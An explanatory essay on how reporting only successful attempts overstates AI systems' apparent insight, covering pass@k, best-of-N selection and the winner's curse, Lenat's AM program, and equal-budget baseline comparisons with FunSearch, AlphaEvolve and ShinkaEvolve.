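# How Reporting Only the Successful Attempts Inflates the Apparent Insight of AI Systems

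## What selective reporting of attempts is

Selective reporting of attempts means publishing the successful attempts at a problem and leaving out the failed ones. It matters in artificial intelligence because many systems work by producing large numbers of possible answers, most of them wrong or useless, and the public usually sees only the few that worked. Readers who judge such a system by its published answers will tend to overestimate its ability.

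Suppose two systems present identical proofs of the same open problem. One system wrote its proof on a single try. The other wrote several thousand proofs, and a program discarded all but one. A reader who sees only the final proof can verify that the theorem is true and that each system can produce such a proof at least once. Without knowing how many attempts each system made, the reader can't tell which is more likely to solve the next problem, or how many attempts it would need to succeed again.

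The generator is the model or program that produces candidates, and a candidate is one output that might be a solution, such as a proof, a program, an idea or a text. An attempt is one complete try at a problem and may contain many candidates. A checker is an automatic test that accepts only correct candidates. The usual example is Lean, a proof assistant that verifies every step of a proof in a formal language. A judge is a person or model that assesses candidates but can be wrong, such as a referee reading a proof in English. The denominator is the number of attempts, or of problems attempted, from which the reported successes came. The success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, and it is meaningful only for a stated set of problems and a stated budget.

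Apparent insight is the ability that a reader infers from an impressive output. Readers can overestimate it even when every published sentence is true. Treating a good proof as decent evidence of a good mathematician works tolerably well for human authors, because nobody writes ten thousand complete proofs of one theorem. The same inference fails for an AI system that can write that many overnight.

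### Where selection enters

There are at least five places between the generator and the reader where a person or program can keep the successful attempts and drop the rest.

1. Among the candidates within a run. A program produces 1,000 arrangements of circles in a square and prints the densest.
2. Among runs. A team starts the same search ten times from different random seeds and describes the run that went best.
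3. Among model versions or settings. Developers try four prompts on two models, and their write-up mentions the pair that worked.
4. Among problems. A company points a model at 300 open problems and announces the six it solved.
5. In what people decide to publish. A mathematician whose chatbot fails on her conjecture drops the matter; a colleague whose chatbot succeeds writes a paper.

The effects of selecting at several stages multiply. Suppose a solution is the best of 100 candidates, from the best of 10 runs, under the best of 4 settings, on the only one of 50 problems that was solved. It was selected from 200,000 candidates. An author who reports only the 100 understates the total by a factor of 2,000.

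The computer's logs record the number of candidates, and a careful team can keep track of its runs, settings and problems. But nobody has a count of unpublished failures across a whole field, because they are scattered among people who never share them with each other. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, the mathematician Terence Tao spoke of "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures."

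Searching by producing many candidates and keeping the good ones is a respectable way to solve a problem, provided that the failures stay on the record. The same article describes a good example from 2025, when Tao, Javier Gómez-Serrano and two mathematicians at Google DeepMind worked with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes programs and a genetic algorithm mutates and selects among them. By late May they had tried it on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution for 23, matched it for 36, and fell short for 8. If the team had announced only the 23 improvements, each would have been just as real, but readers could not have known that the system improved on the best known solution in about a third of cases. The total of 67 also needs some care. The team learned to write better prompts as it went along, so the system was not quite the same for every problem,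 and the total does not count the programs behind each result.

### What a reader can get wrong

Leaving out the failures can mislead about three separate matters, and evidence that settles one of them often leaves the others open.

Selecting one output from many doesn't affect its correctness if a checker accepted it, because a proof that passes Lean is as correct on the ten-thousandth candidate as on the first. But when a judge scores the candidates, picking the highest-scoring one favours those that scored too high because of luck or the judge's blind spots, so the winner tends to be somewhat worse than its score suggests. A panel's high score for an essay is less reliable if the panel chose that essay from 500 than if it read only that one.

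A published proof doesn't show how often the generator succeeds, even if a perfect checker has verified it. Whether a low success rate is a defect depends on the use. A system that succeeds once in three thousand tries may be well worth having if tries take few resources and a checker exists, but it is close to worthless if a specialist must read every candidate.

Selective reporting can also obscure whether the credit for a selected output belongs to the generator, the checker or judge that recognised it, the amount of computation, or a person who guided the process. Ernest Ryu, then a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave Quanta Magazine an unusually open account of such a case. He used ChatGPT to prove that an optimisation method Yurii Nesterov proposed in 1983 converges to the right answer. The model kept giving him incorrect proofs that contained correct partial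 results before the error. Ryu checked each answer and put the sound pieces into the next prompt. A simplified version took about 12 hours over three days, and the full result took a few more days. Someone who saw only the finished proof might credit the model with an insight that lay partly in Ryu's choice of which pieces to keep, though even with his account it is hard to say how large that part was.

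### An early case: Lenat's AM

The problem is much older than language models. Lenat's Stanford doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976), described a program of the same name that was meant to do elementary mathematical research. AM began with 115 simple set-theory concepts and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. It kept an agenda of small tasks, such as finding examples of a concept or generalising it, and repeatedly carried out the task with the best supporting reasons. It could define new concepts and notice regularities, but it could not prove anything. Within about an hour of computing time, it went from sets to numbers, multiplication and primes, then to conjectures that its user recognised as the unique factorisation theorem and Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes). Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalled that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent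 machines within reach, but that no automated super-mathematicians followed.

AM is a useful example because Lenat, its author, counted its failures as well as its successes. Of about 200 new concepts, he rated about 130 acceptable, meaning that one could defend the program's reasons for exploring them. He thought about two dozen of those were significant. He called the remaining sixty or seventy of the 200 "real losers". By Lenat's own estimate, then, about one new concept in eight was significant, but this was his judgment rather than the result of a check.

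The estimates are rough. In another chapter Lenat put the figures at 25 winning concepts, 100 acceptable and 60 losing. *Evaluating AM* (1976), a draft of the evaluation chapter from June of that year, lists only about 100 new concepts, at least fifty of them acceptable and about a dozen significant. The significant share is nearly the same in the thesis, but the acceptable share rises from half to about two thirds. The thesis also compares AM's results with the level of an undergraduate mathematics major, rather than a high-school student as in the draft. Longer runs or more lenient grading might explain the change.

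The short accounts of AM include very little about its failures. In the abstract of *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, a 1977 conference paper, Lenat wrote that AM rediscovers hundreds of common concepts in one hour. The thesis abstract has nearly the same phrase. This is hard to reconcile with a total of about 200 new concepts, a third of them losers. Anyone who read only the abstract would have thought far better of AM than Lenat did in chapter 7 of the thesis, where he counted two moments of great insight and about twenty times as many of "stupid misdirection".

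Lenat also selected among runs, as he admitted in a footnote. The task-by-task record he printed comes from "perhaps the best overall run" and omits some of the duller tasks. AM made its very best discoveries in other runs, so the list of highlights draws on more runs than the printed record shows. One run took about an hour of processor time, and the whole project took about 500 hours, including computing other than full runs. Lenat also added some of the heuristics to fix particular problems he had seen, so the settings were not fixed in advance.

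Lenat also tested which parts of the program mattered. When he made AM pick at random from the top twenty tasks on its agenda instead of taking the best one, each major discovery took only about three times as much computing. But AM no longer seemed sensible, because it dropped topics halfway and returned to them a dozen steps later. Much of what onlookers saw as intelligence therefore lay in the order of the steps, and much less in the discoveries. The heuristics still mattered, because progress slowed by at least a factor of 100 when he let AM draw from the entire agenda, kept every task on it however poor, and started all the concepts with equal ratings. The choice of starting concepts mattered too. After Lenat removed the concept of equality, AM never discovered numbers.

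The user's contribution is easy to overlook. Lenat described the printed run as unaided, yet the record shows the user supplying algorithms for square roots, factorisations and divisors, each time because AM's own was too slow. This help was minor, since AM had already defined the operations. Lenat contributed more to one of the two ideas he counted as AM's most original, a definition of numbers with unusually many divisors. AM produced the definition and found a regularity in the numbers' prime factors. Lenat then worked out the theory by hand, and later learned that Ramanujan had published the same definition in 1915. In the draft chapter *Evaluating AM*, he wrote that the very best examples of AM in action needed a human developer to bring them to fruition.

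The best-known critique of AM concerns what produced the program's results. In their case study of AM, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) found its techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance", and argued that a field which builds impressive programs without stating their theoretical content clearly gives later researchers nothing firm to build on. The version reprinted by Partridge and Wilks (1990) opens with an older habit among doctoral students, who would write a large program, obtain one or two impressive printouts and publish. Researchers had since begun to add a statement of how the program worked, but in some cases the statement did not match the program, and the writer played this down. This criticism differs from a charge of hiding failures, which would not hold against Lenat because he printed so many of his. But a selected printout and a vague account of the mechanism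 do similar damage, because both leave the reader to guess where the result came from.

In notes answering a critique of AM, Lenat (1982) maintained that he had reported the control structure accurately. He allowed that the program had about 150 rules in a stricter sense, some of them very big, whereas the published count was 243. He also agreed that the "obscurities" his critic had listed were at the heart of how AM worked. They concerned how AM automatically wrote and tested tiny programs in Lisp, its own language. Lenat called this ability a fundamental source of AM's power.

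The computer scientist Tom Dietterich later called AM a success for its novel behaviour but a methodological failure, because nobody had run the follow-up studies that would explain why it succeeded and where it failed. This seems a little harsh, since Haase credited Lenat's later work on a successor program, Eurisko, as an unusual effort to explain AM's troubles. Haase also rebuilt parts of both programs and studied AM's most celebrated step, from sets to numbers.

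AM had Lenat's definition of equal lists and had generalised it to lists of the same size. A heuristic named CANONIZE then built a function that replaced every element of a list with the same token, T, so that any two lists of the same size became identical. Lenat named the resulting class of collections of T's "Numbers", and in doing so he connected the tokens to the idea of quantity. AM used CANONIZE only once. The heuristic could recognise only a handful of relations, fixed from the start, and could do nothing further with the concept it had produced. A reader who learns that a program went from sets to numbers will naturally suppose that it can make other leaps of that kind, but AM could make only this one.

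## What choosing from many attempts does to the evidence

Lenat printed what was perhaps AM's best run, and a reader who knows this will discount the run a little. How much to discount a selected result is largely a question of probability. The simplest case is a generator that either solves a problem or fails.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose that a generator solves a certain problem with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent, so the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that it succeeds at least once is therefore

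1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, a single attempt will almost certainly fail. But 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 give a 95% chance.

Researchers call this probability pass@k, and they usually average it over a set of problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to test Codex, an OpenAI model that writes Python programs, on 164 hand-written problems. They counted a program as correct if it passed the problem's unit tests, which check its results on chosen inputs. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each, and 70.2% with 100 samples each. Without the value of k, a reader who saw only the second figure would think Codex much more capable than a reader who saw only the first.

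The obvious way to measure pass@k is to make k attempts at each problem and note whether any succeeded. This gives only a single yes or no per problem, so the result depends heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues instead drew n = 200 samples per problem, counted the c correct ones, and worked out how often a random group of k samples from the 200 would contain no correct one. Their estimate for one problem is

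pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If 2 of the 200 samples are correct and k is 100, a random group of 100 misses both with probability (100/200) × (99/199), or about 25%, so the estimate is 75%. It is tempting to put the observed success rate of 1% into the simpler formula, which would give 63%. Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut is biased. It comes out too low on average, because the curve flattens as p rises: a lucky sample that overstates p raises the answer by less than an equally unlucky one lowers it.

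The estimator requires both n and c, and selective reporting leaves out at least one of them. The n samples must also be separate answers to the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that use the number of test cases for a single program as n, which makes one attempt look like many.

The best temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's outputs are, also depends on the number of attempts. For one of the smaller Codex models, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8. A developer who needs only one success in 100 attempts benefits from a higher temperature, even though it makes each single answer less reliable.

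### Unequal problems and attempts that influence each other

The simple formula is inaccurate when applied to a whole set of problems. If Codex had solved every problem with probability 28.8%, ten samples would have solved 97% of them, and 100 samples would have solved practically all. With 100 samples it solved only 70.2%, because the problems differed enormously in difficulty. Chen and colleagues give three examples, which a single sample solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With 100 samples, the first two are almost certain to be solved, but the third has only a 39% chance.

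Variation in p between problems makes the curve rise more slowly. In a made-up example where the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 50%, the expected share of problems still unsolved after k attempts at each is the average of (1 − p)^k, which is 1/(k + 1). Nine attempts would therefore leave 10% of the problems unsolved, compared with only 0.2% if every problem had p = 50%.

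Real test sets behave more like the mixed set. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analysed repeated attempts by the Pythia family of small models at 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the failure rate fell exponentially with k, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all problems, it fell much more slowly, as a power of k. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this slow decline appears when enough of the problems have success probabilities very close to zero and, under mild conditions, only then. If the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1), the average failure rate eventually falls as k^(−b).

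In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 samples for each of a set of mathematics problems. For many of the problems, the correct answer appeared, but rarely. A model can therefore be able to produce a solution that it would almost never give if asked once.

Samples from one prompt are technically independent, because the model doesn't remember its earlier answers. But a misconception that spoils one proof will often spoil the next, which makes p low for that problem even if the model is good on average. A reader who knows only the average should therefore lower their estimate of p for a problem after each failure. In the evenly spread example, the chance of success on the next attempt falls from one half at the start to one tenth after eight failures. Later attempts can also build on earlier ones. When Ryu put the sound parts of failed proofs into his next prompt,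 p presumably rose, so a formula with a fixed p doesn't describe his attempts.

*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) proves that someone with a limited budget will solve the most problems by trying each one once, then cycling through the unsolved ones. This holds for any mixture of difficulties, as long as the attempts are independent. The strategy is sensible, but a team that follows it will finish with a list of solved problems that happened to suit the generator, and often a long list of unsolved ones. The solved problems are then a poor guide to the success rate on the next problem.

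Comparisons between systems also depend on the number of attempts, k, since a base model can overtake a version trained to reason once both have enough attempts. Scores on tests such as FrontierMath Erdős, where systems make repeated attempts at open problems, therefore need to be reported with the number of attempts.

### The best of N candidates

Many outputs get a score instead of a pass or fail. If the scores vary, the highest of several tends to be above average even when the candidates are all equally good. An appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) has a short proof. If a single score falls below some value x with probability F(x), all N scores fall below it with probability F(x)^N, which is smaller, so the highest score is more likely than a single score to reach x.

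If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. There is no simple exact formula for the best of N, but *Accurate Approximation to the Extreme Order Statistics of Gaussian Samples* (Chen and Tyler, 1999) gives a good approximation, Φ⁻¹(0.5264^(1/N)), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The gains shrink so quickly that even the best of ten billion is only about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean, according to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an online guide to such formulas.

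Whether a high score means high quality depends on the judge. Suppose that each candidate's score is its true quality plus a judging error, that the two are independent and normally distributed, and that they vary equally. If a candidate scores well above average, its quality and the judge's error are equally likely explanations, so on average each accounts for half of the lead. In general, the expected share due to quality is

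(variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Suppose the candidates' true quality and the judge's errors each have a standard deviation of 1, so the scores have a standard deviation of about 1.41. Among 100 candidates, the winner's score is on average 3.5 above the mean, but its true quality is only about 1.8 above the mean. With 1,000 candidates, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. The larger search finds a better candidate but overstates its quality by more. If the judge's errors have twice the standard deviation of quality, only a fifth of the winner's lead reflects true quality.

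This is the winner's curse, which Smith and Winkler (2006) studied in *The Optimizer's Curse* for business decisions where a manager estimates the value of several options and picks the highest estimate. *Optimizer's curse*, an online reference entry, quotes their simplest example, in which three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, all of which is error. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected some of the paper's other figures, which had come from a faulty simulation, but kept the conclusion that the chosen option falls less short of its estimate when the true values lie further apart. For example, a judge choosing from one excellent essay and 99 dreadful ones will probably pick the excellent one and overrate it only slightly.

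The standard remedy is to pull every estimate towards the average before comparing them, pulling noisier estimates more. Philip Dawid pointed out in 1994 that this needs no further correction for having picked the highest. As Senn (2008) relates, Dawid argued that a Bayesian conclusion already takes account of all the data, so it stays the same whether the analyst chose the question before or after looking at them. But the argument requires all the data and a sound prior view of how good the candidates were likely to be, so it is little help to someone who has read only the winning essay and may not know how the others turned out.

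A second opinion on the winning attempt is often easier to get. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved that the bias from selection is limited by how much the choice depended on the noise in the estimates. If a new judge scores the winner and its errors are unrelated to the first judge's, the choice did not depend on those errors, so the second score is free of the winner's curse. This works well against luck, but much less well if both judges are copies of the same model, because they will tend to overrate the same things.

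Picking the top score is also an unreliable way to find the best candidate when there are many. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains that, when two measures are imperfectly correlated, the chance that the same candidate ranks first on both falls as the number of candidates grows. The top scorer is still likely to be good, but at least one of the rejected candidates is probably better.

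### What a checker settles

A perfect checker removes the winner's curse for correctness, because it makes no errors for a search to exploit. The curse can come back if several proofs pass and someone picks the one a model rates as most elegant. That proof is correct, but the model has probably overrated its elegance.

Results from Codex give an idea of how much a checker contributes. Chen and colleagues trained a version called Codex-S, which solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. They then drew 100 samples per problem and compared two ways of picking one. They solved 77.5% of the problems by picking a sample that passed the unit tests, and 44.5% by picking the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability per token (a word or piece of a word). Both methods had the same correct programs to choose from, but picking by probability gave only about a sixth of the improvement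 that picking by unit tests did.

Brown and colleagues warn that unit tests are less comprehensive than proof checkers and can accept wrong programs or reject right ones. Suppose that a generator is right 1% of the time and that the tests accept all of its right programs and 2% of its wrong ones. Of every 10,000 programs, about 100 are right and 198 are wrong but pass, so two thirds of the accepted programs are wrong. Drawing more samples doesn't change this proportion. If the generator were right 20% of the time, about 93% of the programs that passed the same tests would be right.

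In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed that false acceptances of this kind limit what repeated sampling can achieve, no matter how many attempts are made. Weaker models also produced more false acceptances on two sets of programming problems. When Stroebl and colleagues penalized wrong answers that were accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

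Even a perfect checker leaves the success rate unknown, since one accepted proof establishes only that p is greater than zero.

### One success from an unknown number of attempts

A reader who sees a correct proof usually wants to infer something about the system that produced it. It might be an able system, which solves problems of a certain kind 20% of the time, or a weak one, which solves them 1% of the time. To update, the reader multiplies her prior odds that the system is able by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the system is able divided by its probability if the system is weak.

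With a single attempt, the ratio is 20% to 1%, or 20 to 1. Now suppose the developers made k attempts and would have published one success if they had any. Then the published success shows only that at least one of the k attempts succeeded.

| Attempts made | Able system succeeds at least once | Weak system succeeds at least once | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 20 |
| 10 | 89% | 10% | 9.3 |
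| 30 | 99.9% | 26% | 3.8 |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 63% | 1.6 |
| 300 | nearly 100% | 95% | 1.05 |

A reader who began with even odds that the system was capable would be 95% confident that it was after a success in a single attempt. She would be only 51% confident after a success in 300 attempts, even if the proof were identical.

The reader usually doesn't know k, and even a modest suspicion that it was large makes a reported success much weaker evidence of ability. Suppose she thinks there was a 90% chance of one attempt and a 10% chance of 300, whichever system it was. The able system then succeeds at least once with probability 28%, and the weak one with probability about 10%, so the ratio drops from 20 to 2.7. It drops because a weak system hardly ever succeeds in one attempt, so most of its published successes come from the cases where it had 300. If the reader thinks one attempt and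 300 are equally likely, the ratio is only 1.25.

Developers can fix most of this by also reporting which attempt succeeded. If they stop at the first success, on attempt t, the ratio is 20 × (0.80/0.99)^(t − 1). A success on the first attempt favours the able system by 20 to 1. On the fifteenth, the evidence is about even. On the fiftieth, it favours the weak system by about 1,700 to 1, since an able system would hardly ever fail 49 times in a row. A company might omit the attempt number because it would weaken the company's claim, or simply through carelessness, and an outsider can't tell which.

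Selected evidence can be more informative than unselected evidence. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) compared the highest values from a large sample with the same number of values taken at random. They found that either set can be more informative, depending on the shape of the distribution, and in particular on its reverse hazard rate (the density at a point divided by the probability of falling below it).

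Suppose an able system solves very hard problems 1% of the time and a weak one 0.01% of the time. Both nearly always fail on a single attempt, so one attempt is little help in telling them apart. If each system makes 300 attempts, the able one has a 95% chance of at least one success and the weak one about 3%. A reader who knows that there were 300 attempts therefore learns a lot from whether the best of them succeeded. So the evidence in the earlier examples was weak because the reader didn't know the number of attempts, or because there were so many that the weak system was bound to succeed too.

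### How much selection can add

Even without a reported number of attempts, a published success can be evidence of ability, because some outputs are so improbable that a poor generator would not produce them in any feasible number of attempts.

Let P(y) be the probability that a generator produces a particular output y in one try. If someone picks one of N candidates, the result can be y only if y is among them, which has probability at most N × P(y). Selection can therefore multiply the probability of an output by at most N. In bits, where each bit stands for a factor of two, it adds at most log2 N, which is about 10 bits for a thousand candidates and 20 for a million. The earlier example selected from 200,000 candidates in several stages, so its limit is less than 18 bits.

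Someone typing at random would need 12,000 bits of luck to produce a particular formal proof of 2,000 characters written with 64 different symbols. Many other correct proofs may exist, so a generous assumption is that one random text in 2^1000 is a correct proof. Even then, typing and checking a million random texts would supply only about 20 of the 1,000 bits required, far too few to explain a long correct proof by luck and checking alone. The other 980 must come from the generator, including whatever it learned in training or received in the prompt.

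This is a strong argument against the crudest dismissal of AI results, but it is easy to conclude too much from it. Most of a proof's content is grammar, notation and standard steps, so a fairer comparison is with a generator that writes competent routine mathematics and lacks only the key idea. If that idea is one choice among a thousand plausible ones, specifying it takes about ten bits, and a thousand attempts would have a good chance of including it. Selection may therefore supply only a tiny fraction of the proof but everything a mathematician admires in it. Counting bits also can't distinguish a proof the generator worked out from one it reproduced from the literature.

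The limit of log2 N bits applies to a single choice. A program that keeps the best of 1,000 candidates, varies it and chooses again can gain up to 10 bits per round, so 100 rounds could add up to 1,000 bits. Evolutionary systems such as AlphaEvolve work this way, and so did Ryu when he carried pieces of one answer into the next prompt. Counting only the last batch of candidates in such a search seriously underestimates how much selection contributed.

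With a perfect pass-or-fail checker, the contribution of selection is simpler to measure. Keeping only correct outputs raises the probability of each one by a factor of 1/p, or log2(1/p) bits, however many candidates the search goes through. Selection must supply 2.3 bits for the able system (p = 20%) and 6.6 bits for the weak one (p = 1%). The difference of 4.3 bits corresponds to the factor of 20 between their success rates on a single attempt.

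Russo and Zou used the same kind of count to bound the winner's curse. If the scores consist of noise with standard deviation σ, the highest of N scores overstates the truth by at most σ√(2 ln N) on average. Showing a random one of the best 100 out of 1,000 attempts, instead of the single best, reduces N in this formula from 1,000 to 10, which lowers the bound from about 3.7σ to about 2.1σ.

Work on language models more often uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far selection has shifted a generator's outputs as a whole. It is the average logarithm of the factor by which selection raised the probability of an output, taken over the outputs that selection produces. For best-of-N, a common formula is

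log N − (N − 1)/N

again with natural logarithms. One can derive it by looking only at ranks. Give each possible output a number u between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that a fresh candidate scores lower. For a single candidate, u is spread evenly. For the best of N, its density is N·u^(N − 1). The divergence is the average of log N + (N − 1) log u under that density, and since log u averages −1/N, the formula follows. For a million candidates it gives about 18.5 bits, slightly less than the 20 in the simpler argument. The 20 is a maximum for any single output, and the 18.5 is an average.

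Several papers treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound and that the true value can be far lower. In their example, a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a judge scores 1 higher. The best answer can only be a 1 no matter how many are sampled, so the divergence never exceeds one bit, while the formula's value grows without limit as N increases. The formula is nearly right when the generator is very unlikely to produce the same answer twice among the N candidates and the scores have no ties. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved the same bound in a different way and extended it to other measures of divergence.

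KL divergence does not measure quality, correctness or insight. If the judge favors long answers, all 18.5 bits could come from selecting for length. Selection can also make a large difference to how the system looks even when the divergence is small. Beirami and colleagues also showed that, when the same judge scores both, the best of N beats a single candidate from the same generator in at most N/(N + 1) of comparisons, and in exactly that fraction when there are no ties. The best of 99 would then win 99% of the time with a divergence of only about five bits, and a reader who saw the two sets of outputs side by side could easily think they came from different models.

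### Discarded tries in human work

One objection is that people discard most of their ideas too. A mathematician may try fifty approaches that fail before she finds a proof, and nobody asks her how many attempts she made. If her proof shows insight, it seems unfair to deny that a program has shown insight because it failed more often.

As the objection says, failed attempts don't rule out insight. The arithmetic also applies to people. If a thousand mathematicians have worked on a problem and one solves it, her success is weaker evidence of exceptional ability than if only she had tried. But an individual has time for few complete attempts at one theorem, and in the table above a success in ten attempts still favours the able system by 9 to 1.

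It also matters who discards the failed attempts. The mathematician rejects most of her bad ideas before anyone else sees them, and this judgement is a large part of what people mean by her ability. An AI system should be judged the same way. If a model abandons forty approaches in its reasoning and then submits one proof, it has made one attempt, and it should get credit for abandoning the right ones. If it submits forty proofs and Lean rejects thirty-nine, the success should be credited to the model and Lean together. That combined result may satisfy someone who will always use both, but it is a bad guide to how the model will do on a question that Lean can't check. Codex-S, for example, solved far fewer problems without the unit tests.

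## Experiments that give random sampling the same budget as discovery systems

An AI discovery system usually combines a language model with a search procedure that decides which of the model's outputs to keep and build on. When the system sets a record, the result may be due to the procedure, the model, or simply the number of outputs tried. An equal-budget baseline is a fairly direct way to find out. Researchers run a much simpler method with the same model and the same amount of money, or the same number of outputs, and compare its results with the system's. The simplest such method is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and keep the best answer.

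### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, is the ancestor of many current systems of this kind. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied it mainly to the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible without any three lying on a line. Each point is a list of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, so in eight dimensions (n = 8) there are 6,561 points. According to *X-evolve* (2025), a later paper on the problem, there are about 10^779 ways to choose 512 of them, too many for anyone to try them all.

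FunSearch looks for a short program that builds the set. A person supplies an evaluator, which measures the size of the set, and a skeleton program, which repeatedly adds the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. The language model writes only the function that assigns the priorities. The first version of this function gives every point the same priority.

In each round, FunSearch puts two earlier programs into a prompt in order of score and has the model write the next version. The evaluator runs the new program, discards it if it fails or takes too long, and otherwise stores it with its score. High-scoring programs and short ones are more likely to appear in later prompts. FunSearch keeps its programs in separate groups, or islands. Every four hours it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island.

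Romera-Paredes and colleagues used Codey, a model they chose for speed over quality, and needed on the order of a million samples to get their results. They thought the model used little context about the problem, and described it as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas".

AlphaEvolve follows the same loop as FunSearch with stronger models and fuller prompts, and it rewrites whole files of up to hundreds of lines, where FunSearch rewrote one function of 10 to 20. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a comparison in which AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples and FunSearch millions. These figures count only calls to the language model. In the mode the team normally used to find good constructions, each program is itself a search method that gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the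 best construction so far, and it may try millions of constructions in that time. Ordinary numerical search therefore does much of the selecting, and the sample count leaves out most of the candidates, which makes AlphaEvolve's search look much smaller than it is.

### Counting failed runs and failed problems

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. Romera-Paredes and colleagues state in their methods section that only 4 of 140 runs reached that size. At that rate, someone repeating the experiment would need about 24 runs for an even chance of finding a set that large.

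A related problem, finding good admissible sets, was much easier. An admissible set is a recipe for combining small cap sets into large ones, and a good one raises the lower bound on how fast cap sets can grow with the dimension. Every run on admissible sets beat the previous bound, and 60% of the runs on one 12-dimensional case found a set of the full possible size. A reader who knew only that FunSearch had broken both records could not have told that it did so almost routinely on this problem but rarely on the other.

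Georgiev and colleagues similarly set out to report every problem they tried, even those they attempted only briefly. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known results for 23 of their 67 problems. But the team chose the problems, and could restate most of them as a search for a largest or smallest number, which is the kind of task AlphaEvolve was built for. Some also had known solutions. The improvement rate of about a third is therefore weak evidence of how AlphaEvolve would perform on open problems in general.

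AlphaEvolve also did much better whenever the user was an expert on the particular problem, and even a tiny hint could help. In one experiment, the team wanted small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite plane of q² points that satisfy a certain condition on lines. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out roughly q log q points. The team then told it that sets leaving out about q^(3/2) points were possible, which is far better for large q, but not how to construct them. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fraction of that number, and eventually found several that left out about q^(3/2).

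A full list of the problems attempted lets readers calculate the success rate, but not judge whether a simpler method would have done as well. Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that experts using more traditional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements.

### Two baselines at twenty dollars a problem

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares discovery systems with two simple methods. The first, independent sampling, sends the same prompt to a model many times, runs all the resulting programs and keeps the best. The second, conditioned sampling, asks for 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran successfully, adds them and their scores to the prompt, and asks for 20 more. After ten rounds it starts over. Neither method favours high-scoring programs until it picks the best one at the end.

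AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so the main comparison was with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same general design. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) had presented it in *ShinkaEvolve* as needing far fewer resources than its predecessors. They work at Sakana AI, as does Risi, and Gideoni did part of the work as an intern there, so the team that ran the comparison had no obvious motive to make ShinkaEvolve look bad.

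All the methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models, the same plain prompts and a budget of $20 per problem. Gemini's training data ended several months before AlphaEvolve came out, so the models could not have memorised its answers. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025) warns of such memorisation, since any model trained after the FunSearch paper may have seen the program behind the record cap set.

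The nine mathematical problems came from the paper that introduced AlphaEvolve. The table gives the best value each method found, and whether a higher or lower value is better.

| Problem | Record before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.5098 | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
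| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.88922 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.14465 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Distance ratio for 16 points (lower) | 12.890 | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
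| Heilbronn triangles, 11 points (higher) | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions (higher) | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Total radius of 26 circles in a square (higher) | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

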